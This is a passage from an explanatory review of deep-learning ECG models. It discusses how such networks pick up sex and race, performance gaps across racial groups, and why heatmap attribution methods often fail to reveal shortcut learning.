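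The results also differed by sex, although sex was not an input to the network. The score correlated more strongly with ejection fraction in men (−0.49) than in women (−0.39), and more strongly with heart-wall thickness in women (0.34) than in men (0.11). Stenhede and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned that heart failure takes different forms in men and women. They add that it could equally have learned differences in how doctors diagnose heart failure in each sex, since its training labels came from doctors' diagnoses.

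## Race

It is as hard to tell what a network has learned about race as what it has learned about sex. In most of these studies, race means the group patients named when they registered at a hospital. That group is related to ancestry, income, neighbourhood and access to doctors, and researchers rarely know which of these an ECG reflects.

### Reading race from the ECGs of healthy people

*Non-genetic factors determine deep learning identified ECG differences*, a 2025 paper in *npj Cardiovascular Health*, describes a network trained to tell from an ECG whether a person identified as Black or White. Researchers at Mass General Brigham started with about 10 million ECGs, recorded from 1.76 million people between 1971 and 2021, and excluded people with heart or brain disease.

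The best network was right more than 86% of the time, with similar accuracy in men and women. As with the network that identified cohorts, this accuracy is hard to judge without knowing the makeup of the test group.

Noseworthy, Attia and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing and Mitigating Bias in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, trained a network to sort patients into five racial and ethnic groups. Its AUROC was 0.84 for Black patients and 0.76 for White patients, so race can be predicted from the ECG, though less easily than sex.

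Armoundas reports that the QRS complex played a significant role in the Massachusetts network's decisions. QRS duration is unlikely to explain this. In *Electrocardiographic Findings in Brazilian Adults without Heart Disease*, the typical duration was 92 milliseconds in White, Brown and Black men. The direction of the T wave differed more, at 40 degrees in White men and 34 in Black men. If the published ranges cover about 95% of the men, using this direction to distinguish White from Black men would give an AUROC of only about 0.57. Racial categories in Brazil differ from those in Massachusetts, but these figures suggest that a network has to combine many small differences or use details of the waves that standard measurements leave out.

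### Are the differences genetic?

The paper's title attributes the differences to non-genetic factors, and Armoundas gives two reasons. The patterns the network used looked similar in Black and White people at birth but changed with age. The network also did better in high-income groups, because it more often mistook White people with low incomes for Black people.

The income result is the stronger argument. If the network detected only ancestry, a White person's income should make little difference to its output. Something that accompanies poverty, perhaps high blood pressure or body weight, may make the ECGs of poorer White people resemble those of Black people. Restricting the study to healthy people would not necessarily remove such effects, because people who rarely see a doctor can have undiagnosed disease.

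The argument from birth is weaker, because genes can have effects that appear only later. For example, the signal of sex in the ECG is much stronger after puberty than in young children, even though chromosomes determine sex before birth.

The recording site is another possible explanation. The ECGs came from several hospitals over 50 years, during which the machines must have changed. If Black patients and poorer White patients tended to use the same hospitals, the network could have recognised a hospital's equipment and made the errors that Armoundas describes. This factor would be non-genetic but unrelated to the heart. Armoundas describes no comparison within a single hospital or machine, and no genetic data.

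*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, including at other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalise well, and the paper concluded that the networks had predicted race through known confounders. ECG models that predict race could have the same problem.

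The evidence from Massachusetts therefore supports the claim that non-genetic factors contribute to the differences, but not that they explain all of them. A more direct test would measure genetic ancestry in people who report the same race and have similar incomes, weight and blood pressure, then check whether the network's score varies with ancestry. A 2026 review, *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, repeats the claim that the differences are largely non-genetic. It adds that such findings do not make ECG networks inherently biased, but show why developers should test them for fairness.

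### Detecting a weak heart in different racial groups

Noseworthy and colleagues also asked whether a network that detects a weakly pumping heart works equally well in every group. The developers had trained it on 44,959 patients, of whom 96.2% were non-Hispanic White. In 52,870 other patients, the AUROC was 0.931 for White, 0.937 for Black, 0.937 for Hispanic and 0.961 for Asian patients.

The estimates for the smaller groups are imprecise. The test included only 651 Black patients. If 8% of them had a weak heart, about the same share as in the validation by Carter and colleagues, there were 52 cases, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.89 to 0.98.

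The researchers then trained a network on White patients only, and its AUROC was at least 0.930 in every group. Like a network trained on one sex, this one had no shortcut to learn, so race is not necessary for detecting a weak heart. But the original network also had little opportunity to learn the shortcut, because so few of its patients were from other groups. Its equal performance is therefore weak evidence about networks trained on more mixed populations.

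Hsieh and colleagues tested this more thoroughly in 2026. They further trained a foundation model on three sets of equal size, one with only White patients, one with only non-White patients and one with about half of each.

| Patients tested | AUROC, trained on White patients | AUROC, trained on non-White patients | AUROC, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.907 | 0.907 | 0.910 |
| Black | 0.925 | 0.908 | 0.916 |
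| Asian | 0.907 | 0.900 | 0.925 |

The version trained without any Black patients did at least as well on Black patients as the other two versions. However, all three started from the same model, pretrained on 983,200 ECGs from several countries, so even the White-only version may have benefited from earlier exposure to other groups.

A model can also perform worse in White patients. *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.917 in Hispanic patients and 0.849 in non-Hispanic White patients at external sites. The model's AUROC was 0.918 in all patients under 60, so age could explain the gap if the White patients were older. Comparing the groups within age bands would test this.

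### Predicting heart failure in young Black women

The largest racial gap in these studies appeared in a harder task, predicting whether a patient would develop heart failure within five years. Kaur, Hughes and colleagues trained a network to do this in *Race, Sex and Age Disparities in the Performance of ECG Deep Learning* (preprint 2023, journal article 2024). They used ECGs from 290,252 patients at Stanford, 4.0% of whom were Black.

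The AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.79 in all four racial and ethnic groups, and it differed by only 0.01 between men and women. It fell with age, from 0.80 in patients under 40 to 0.66 in those over 80. The racial gap appeared only when the researchers divided patients by both race and age. Among patients under 40, the AUROC was 0.69 for Black patients (95% interval 0.64 to 0.75), 0.80 for White patients, 0.81 for Hispanic patients and 0.82 for Asian patients. Young Black women accounted for most of the difference.

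Kaur and colleagues tried three ways of closing the gap:

- They trained on equal numbers from each group, which did not help.
- They trained a separate network for each group, which did not help either.
- They gave the network the patient's race, age and sex, which narrowed the gap, but partly by making the predictions worse for other groups.

The first two attempts also reduced the amount of training data, so they do not rule out that the network had seen too few Black patients. The third suggests that the problem was not simply a lack of information about race.

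One likely cause is that some healthy Black women have ECG patterns that doctors would consider abnormal in White patients. Kaur and colleagues show the tracing of a young Black woman with inverted T waves. The network predicted that she had a high risk of heart failure, but she did not develop it.

The labels may also contribute. Kaur and colleagues cite evidence that doctors outside hospitals miss heart failure more often in Black patients and women. Networks that detect a weak heart may show smaller gaps partly because they learn from ultrasound measurements, which depend less on a doctor's suspicion. A network can also learn the doctors' omissions. Suppose that 10% of Black patients and 10% of White patients develop heart failure, but doctors record nine in ten White cases and six in ten Black cases. A network that can detect race would reduce its training error by scoring Black patients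 a third lower for the same tracing. Testing it against the same faulty labels would not reveal the mistake.

Changing the threshold at which a score counts as positive helped most. The best single threshold for everyone was 0.20. Lowering it to 0.15 for Black women under 40 raised the share of cases found by 21 percentage points. The test data contained only 61 cases in this group, so the gain amounts to about 13 women. The share of positive results that were correct also rose slightly, which suggests that chance influenced the result, since lowering a threshold usually reduces that share.

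### Why performance by group cannot settle the question

The ECG contains information about race, and networks sometimes perform differently across racial groups. But the presence or absence of a performance gap does not establish whether a network is using race.

A model can perform differently across racial groups without using race. The disease may be harder to detect in one group, that group's normal ECGs may look different, or its labels may be less accurate. Any of these could explain the result for young Black women in Kaur and colleagues' study.

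A model can rely on race and still have equal AUROCs across racial groups, because raising every Black patient's score by the same amount would not change the AUROC within that group.

Hsieh and colleagues' data show how such a shift could go unnoticed. Their published sensitivities, specificities and predictive values imply that about 17% of the Black patients in the test had a weak heart, compared with 11% of the White patients. Ranking these patients by race alone would give an AUROC of only about 0.53, because there were far fewer Black patients. But race could still change an individual's predicted risk a lot. If an ambiguous tracing meant a 20% risk for a White patient, a network that also used these rates would give a Black patient with the same tracing a risk of about 29%. That figure would be right on average in this population but wrong in a hospital where both groups have the same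 rate.

Leaving race out of the inputs does not prevent a network from using it, since the network may infer race from the tracing. Armoundas warns that this ability could lead to different health outcomes for different racial groups, but the ability alone does not show that any diagnostic network has this effect.

### Tests that would show reliance on race

Researchers can't remove race from a recording the way Pahde and colleagues added noise to one, so they have to change the link between race and the diagnosis. The method that Mussabayeva and colleagues used for the recording device would work here too. If the link is as weak as in Hsieh and colleagues' data, however, the exposed and control models may be nearly identical. Researchers could therefore also build training sets in which race strongly predicts the diagnosis, as Zech and colleagues did with hospitals.

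*Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) describes such an experiment with brain scans. The researchers trained networks to diagnose Alzheimer's disease on data deliberately unbalanced by sex or race. Racially skewed data reduced performance, but less than data skewed by sex did, and the researchers wanted more Black participants before drawing firm conclusions.

Matching offers another test. A researcher could pair Black and White patients of the same age and sex with the same ejection fraction, and compare their scores. A difference could still mean that the network misreads normal variation in one group. A network trained only on White patients provides a control, because it may make such errors but cannot have learned a link between race and disease:

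D = [mean f_mixed(Black) − mean f_mixed(White)] − [mean f_White(Black) − mean f_White(White)]

Here f_mixed is the score from a network trained on both groups, and f_White is the score, on the same scale, from a network trained only on White patients. If D were clearly above zero, the network would have learned from the mixed training data to raise Black patients' scores.

Hsieh and colleagues already have both networks and the test patients, so they could calculate D without collecting new data. Their published results weakly suggest such a shift. Among Black patients, the network trained on both groups had a lower specificity than the White-only network (82.7% versus 85.7%) and found slightly more cases. Among White patients, the two networks had the same specificity. But the difference among Black patients is about 14 extra false alarms, and Hsieh and colleagues do not state whether they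 used one threshold for all groups.

No published study appears to have reversed the link between race and diagnosis for an ECG network or compared matched groups in this way, so it is still unknown whether diagnostic ECG networks rely on race.

### What heatmaps contributed

This research made little use of heatmaps. Noseworthy and colleagues based their conclusion on AUROCs for each group, Kaur and colleagues published sample tracings without saliency maps, and the "heatmap" in Hsieh and colleagues' paper is a coloured table of AUROCs.

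The Massachusetts researchers found that the QRS complex was the part of the heartbeat that mattered for race, as Hicks and colleagues found for sex. A heatmap could therefore hide a diagnostic network's reliance on race as easily as its reliance on sex.

*Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* uses heatmaps more systematically. It ranks brain regions by their importance to the skewed disease network and, separately, to a network that predicts sex or race. Regions that rank high on both lists are possible shortcuts. On an ECG, the QRS complex would often rank high on both lists whether or not the disease network used race.

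A heatmap could be more useful for investigating a specific error, such as the high risk that Kaur and colleagues' network gave the young woman with inverted T waves. If the map highlighted those waves, the researchers could replace them with typical upright ones and see whether her predicted risk fell.

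## How much an ECG heatmap can show

A heatmap can fail to reveal a shortcut for two reasons. The attribution method may misrepresent what the network uses, or the shortcut may look like ordinary heart signal even on an accurate heatmap. A Dutch study tested the first possibility on a large scale.

### Twelve methods on the same networks

In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) compared twelve attribution methods on networks that recognise nine common diagnoses, including atrial fibrillation, bundle branch block and thickened heart muscle. They used 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients at one hospital in Utrecht. For each diagnosis they trained ten copies of the network, which differed only in their random starting weights. The average AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. They trained on nearly all the ECGs and tested on only 1,351, from 250 patients, because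 some attribution methods need a lot of computation for each map.

The researchers first calculated the correlation between each pair of maps that different methods produced for the same network and the same ECG, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. Maps from closely related methods had correlations of up to 0.96, but maps from different families of methods hardly agreed. The families measure different things, so this is not necessarily a fault, but it means that the choice of method largely determines what a reader sees.

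Next they compared the maps that each method produced for the ten copies of a network. The average correlation was 0.52. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many slightly noisy versions of an ECG, was the most consistent at 0.82, and Guided Grad-CAM the least at 0.29. Consistency may be low because the method is unstable or because the copies use different features, which is plausible when several leads carry the same information. Arends and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, which makes this test weaker evidence against the methods than the next two.

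To test whether the maps depend on what a network has learned, the researchers replaced the weights of one atrial fibrillation network with random numbers, layer by layer. A faithful map should then look nothing like the original. They also altered the parts of the ECG that each method had marked as most important, 1% of the data at a time up to 30%, and measured how far the AUROC fell. If a method marks the parts that matter, the AUROC should fall quickly.

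| Method | Map after all weights were random | AUROC after altering the top 30% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Still partly resembled the original | about 0.50 |
| Gradient saliency | Still partly resembled the original | about 0.65 |
| Gradient × input | No resemblance | about 0.65 |
| DeepLiftSHAP | No resemblance | about 0.65 |
| Most other methods | No resemblance, except for guided backpropagation | about 0.75 |
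| Grad-CAM | No resemblance | 0.92 |

SmoothGrad did best on one test and failed the other. A map that persists after everything the network learned is erased must take part of its pattern from the ECG itself, for instance from the steep sides of the QRS complex. This may also explain some of SmoothGrad's good results, because such a map would be consistent between copies of the network, and altering the QRS complex would impair almost any ECG network.

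Altering the regions marked by Grad-CAM, the method that ECG researchers use most, barely affected the diagnosis, so those regions can't have been very important to the network. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022), an earlier comparison of eleven methods, had ranked Grad-CAM first by a large margin. The scoring may explain the difference. Two of that paper's three measures, the localisation score and the pointing game, usually give a high score to a map that falls on the region of the abnormality, which a coarse map can easily do.

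In *Evaluating gradient-based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps*, Storås, Mæland and colleagues tested nine methods on a network that predicts intervals and wave heights. Arends and colleagues report that this network's heatmaps also varied substantially with the method and the task. They conclude that heatmaps are exploratory tools and that anyone who uses one should justify the choice of method and test it on the task at hand.

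### What the median beat removes

The Utrecht networks received median beats instead of raw recordings. The ECG machine's software had lined up the heartbeats in each ten-second recording and computed one median beat for each lead. With ten beats, this reduces random noise to about 40% of its original size. A burst of noise that affects only one beat disappears almost completely, because a median ignores one outlying value. The noise that Pahde and colleagues added to the first second of lead II would have largely vanished before anyone drew a heatmap. Mains hum mostly cancels too, since it isn't synchronised with the heart.

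The researchers used median beats, a reasonable way to keep variation between beats out of their comparison. But the results describe how the methods behave on clean heartbeats, and the methods may be less reliable on raw recordings. Median beats also leave out the irregular timing that doctors use to recognise atrial fibrillation. They still contain filter and gain differences between machines, because these affect every beat in the same way.

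This study shows that many ECG heatmaps are unstable or depend only weakly on the network. It does not show how often a heatmap would expose a shortcut, because none was deliberately introduced.

### Averaging the maps of a whole diagnosis

Most papers show heatmaps for a few patients. Wagner and colleagues proposed a more systematic audit in a 2023 preprint. They first ran sanity checks that any sensible attribution method should pass, and only gradient saliency passed out of the four methods they compared. For each diagnosis, they then took the 100 ECGs with the highest scores, cut the heatmaps into heartbeats, divided each beat into its waves and segments, and averaged the heatmap values for each wave or segment in each lead. The resulting profile shows which waves in which leads matter for a diagnosis, and no single patient can distort it much.

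The profiles agreed with the criteria that cardiologists use. But when the researchers applied TCAV to the same networks, it indicated that the networks also used age and sex. The averaged maps did not show this because neither age nor sex has its own segment of the ECG.

Gradient saliency passed these checks, but in Utrecht it kept some of its pattern after weight randomisation. The results do not contradict each other, because the networks, recordings and tests all differed, but an auditor can't assume that a method that passed one study's checks will be reliable for another network.

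### A network that seemed to know the textbook

*Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification* (Bender, Beinecke and colleagues, 2022) examines the network, trained on Brazilian ECGs, that Graf and colleagues later tested on paced patients. Bender and colleagues took 200 ECGs with atrial fibrillation, 200 with left bundle branch block and 200 normal ones from a Chinese collection. They computed heatmaps with integrated gradients, in which negative values count against the diagnosis, and averaged them by diagnosis, then by lead, then over aligned heartbeats.

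The averages made medical sense. Lead V1, where doctors look for the fine waves of atrial fibrillation, separated the patients from the healthy people best. In healthy people, the P wave had strongly negative values for atrial fibrillation, as expected, since a visible P wave is evidence against it. A T wave pointing in the normal direction also counted against left bundle branch block. The researchers obtained similar results with PTB-XL, recorded decades earlier on other equipment, and concluded that the network had learned textbook cardiology.

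This is fairly good evidence that the network uses the P wave and the QRS complex, but it gives little information about what else the network uses. A map can mark only what is present in the ECG being mapped. If the Brazilian training data contained a local shortcut, such as an artifact of a particular recorder, maps of Chinese and German ECGs could not show it. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that their averages cannot uniquely identify the features the network learned.

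### Why a plausible map does not rule out a shortcut

Researchers still often defend heatmaps by pointing out that they agree with clinical expectations. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* reports that its network placed 61.4% of the importance on the QRS complex, 19.7% on the P wave, 14.2% on the T wave and 4.7% on the baseline, and describes this as clinically expected. The paper supports its maps better than most do. Removing the 20% of the signal ranked highest in the maps reduced the network's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% when 20% was removed at random.

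A shortcut can decide a diagnosis without dominating the map. Suppose a network adds up evidence and reports a disease when the total exceeds 3.5. A wide QRS complex contributes 3, and a faint artifact from the hospital's recorder contributes 1. The map gives the QRS complex 75% of the importance, and a cardiologist would approve of it. Yet without the artifact the total is 3, and the network would not report the disease.

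The choice of ECGs to average makes shortcuts harder to notice. The arrhythmia paper averaged only correctly classified recordings, which leaves out every patient whom a shortcut led the network to misdiagnose. Wagner and colleagues averaged the highest-scoring recordings, in which the textbook signs are probably clearest, but a shortcut is more likely to change the network's diagnosis in borderline cases.

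### Where, but not what

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap shows only which part of the ECG a network uses, not which feature of that part. Suppose two networks each use the voltage of a T wave at two moments, 0.1 and then 0.3 millivolts. Network A adds the two voltages, so its score of 0.4 reflects the size of the wave. Network B subtracts the earlier voltage from the later one, so its score of 0.2 reflects how late the wave peaks. The sizes of the two contributions are 0.1 and 0.3 in both networks, so a heatmap that shows only these sizes is identical for both. If the wave peaked earlier and the two voltages swapped places, A's score would stay at 0.4 and B's would fall to −0.2.

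A map that keeps plus and minus signs would distinguish these two networks. It still would not show whether A responds to a taller wave or a wider one, because either raises the sum.

In Bender and colleagues' work on atrial fibrillation, the heatmaps marked the R peaks but did not show whether the network used the shape of the peaks or the irregular distance between them. Similarly, Arends and colleagues note that a highlighted T wave could refer to its height, its shape or the interval before it ends. They also cite a study in which clinicians rated heatmaps as only marginally helpful, with an average of 0.66 on a scale from −3 to +3.

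### Features that lie apart from the heartbeat

Heatmaps are most useful when the shortcut is in a part of the recording where the heart produces no signal. For example, a calibration pulse might fill the first 0.2 seconds of a ten-second recording, or 2% of it, and receive 40% of the importance. Each moment of the pulse would then have about 33 times as much importance as an average moment elsewhere, which would be obvious on the map.

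*X-Beat* (2026) uses Grad-CAM in this way for a network that reads pictures of printed ECGs. The maps fell mainly on the waveform rather than the grid or margins, and they had almost no correlation (−0.038) with maps from an untrained copy of the network. This is useful evidence against a shortcut in the page layout, but it doesn't exclude one inside the waveform, such as the effect of the ECG machine's filter.

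A bright spot outside the heartbeat also needs a follow-up test. Bender and colleagues found that importance was concentrated on noise and baseline drift in several ECGs that the network misclassified. In one patient with atrial fibrillation, it was concentrated around an artefact in lead V1, and the network gave the condition a probability of only 0.008. In another, it was also concentrated on an artefact, but the network was right, with a probability of about 0.90. Noise can interfere with a network's analysis even if it never predicted a diagnosis in the training data.

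Heatmaps can also suggest that a network relies on a shortcut when it does not. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues added a hospital tag to one class of images and trained some networks that relied on it and some that did not. They then compared each network's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marks only the tag. For gradient saliency on hand radiographs, the similarity was 0.65 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.56 for those that did not. On photographs of dogs, it was 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and slightly higher, 0.76, for those that did not.

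### Disease and age in the same wave

An attribution method computes its heatmap from the network and the ECG, without any information about why the ECG looks as it does. Suppose, as an invented example, that a disease and 20 years of ageing each lower the R wave in one lead from 1.0 to 0.8 millivolts. A young patient with the disease and a healthy older person could then have the same tracing. The network would give both the same score, and even an improved attribution method would give both the same heatmap.

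The same holds for sex, which the network of Hicks and colleagues recognised mainly from the QRS complex. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that networks can classify sex and race from brain scans, although clinicians generally can't identify the features that would allow this. Inspecting maps one at a time therefore assumes a visible cue that may not exist. The paper proposes correlating importance patterns across a whole dataset to find regions linked to the sensitive attribute. On an ECG, such an audit could flag the QRS complex as suspicious, but the QRS complex also contains much of the evidence of disease.

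### Filters and gain

A difference in gain, meaning that one machine records every voltage slightly too large, affects every sample. Suppose that a network recognises such a machine by adding up the size of all the voltages:

s = w Σₙ |xₙ|

Here xₙ is the voltage of sample n and w is a constant. Each sample contributes w|xₙ|, so a map of contributions is a copy of the tracing. An R peak of 1.5 millivolts receives 15 times the importance of a P wave of 0.1 millivolts, and the network appears to concentrate on the QRS complex. Gradient saliency gives every sample the same value, w, so its map is blank. With 3,000 samples, the average share of each is 0.03%. A reader could not tell from either map that the network is measuring gain.

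Frequency heatmaps can show more clearly than ordinary heatmaps that a network relies on noise. Vielhaben and colleagues trained a network to recognise spoken digits after adding low-frequency noise to every recording of zero. The network then classified 98% of recordings with this noise as zero, whatever the speaker had said. Its ordinary heatmap differed from that of a network without this flaw only in the silence before and after the word, while its frequency heatmap highlighted the range from 0 to 50 Hz. For their heartbeat classifier, the ordinary heatmap of a normal beat highlighted the QRS complex, although the mean of the signal was the most important component in 44.3% of the test beats.

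*Time series saliency maps* (2025) shows that computing integrated gradients directly for frequencies is equivalent to using Vielhaben and colleagues' extra layers. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) extends the layers to wavelets, which are short wave patterns used to measure when a frequency occurs and how strong it is. These methods would still miss a gain shortcut, because a higher gain amplifies all frequencies equally.

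### A few examples miss a rare shortcut

In the Alberta test group, 1.5% of patients had a pacemaker or similar device. If a researcher drew five ECGs from such a group at random and printed their heatmaps, the chance that none came from a patient with a device would be 0.985⁵, or about 93%. The researcher would need 199 ECGs for a 95% chance of including at least one. Published examples are rarely random, and choosing clear, typical cases makes such a patient even less likely to appear.

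Averaging more maps does not solve this. Among 100 random ECGs, one or two would come from patients with devices. Even if the pacing spike received all the importance in those maps, it would account for only about 1.5% of the average.

*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) recommends a compromise of dividing images into segments and listing the average saliency of each segment in a table. This revealed shortcuts that hardly affected accuracy. The audit by Wagner and colleagues could produce a similar table if it kept each patient's values before averaging them. A researcher could then sort the table by device, age or recording site.

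People also need to know what they are looking for. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend image classifiers, some of which relied on a planted shortcut. When the researchers did not mention possible shortcuts, none of the explanations led participants to conclusively reject the faulty classifiers. When the researchers did mention them, only participants who received TCAV scores did so, and those who received heatmaps still did not. The experiments covered only images, and the researchers are unsure whether the findings apply to time series such as ECGs.

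### How far clustering and internal features help

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes that verdict. It proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation and argues that some types may be able to detect shortcuts nobody has identified. The clustering methods that found the planted ECG noise also avoid part of the criticism, because they don't need a description of the shortcut in advance.

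Clustering the heatmaps of every ECG with a given diagnosis largely avoids the problem of hand-picked examples. A shortcut in 1.5% of recordings could then form its own cluster, if the collection is large enough and the maps are comparable. Aligning the heartbeats first, as in the averages of Wagner and colleagues, would make the maps easier to compare, but it could also remove artefacts that are not tied to the heartbeat.

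Internal features help a little in showing what the network uses, because separate filters may respond to wide QRS complexes and to tall ones. Arends and colleagues see more promise in counterfactuals, altered versions of an ECG that change the network's output. If shortening the PR interval raises the score for a normal rhythm, the interval affects the output, whereas a heatmap could only mark the area. They warn that the answer depends on the quality of the model that generates the altered ECGs, and they didn't test any counterfactual methods.

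Neither approach separates age from disease in the same wave. A cluster of heatmaps might come mainly from older patients, but that is expected if the disease is more common in old age. A counterfactual that lowers the R wave could represent either an older heart or a diseased one. To separate the two, the researcher has to compare patients of the same age or change the link between age and diagnosis in the training data.

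Differences that cover the whole recording also remain hard to identify, since a person would still have to recognise what a cluster of normal-looking ECGs from one machine has in common. An auditor can test the effect of gain directly, without a heatmap, by multiplying every voltage by 1.1 and counting how many diagnoses change.
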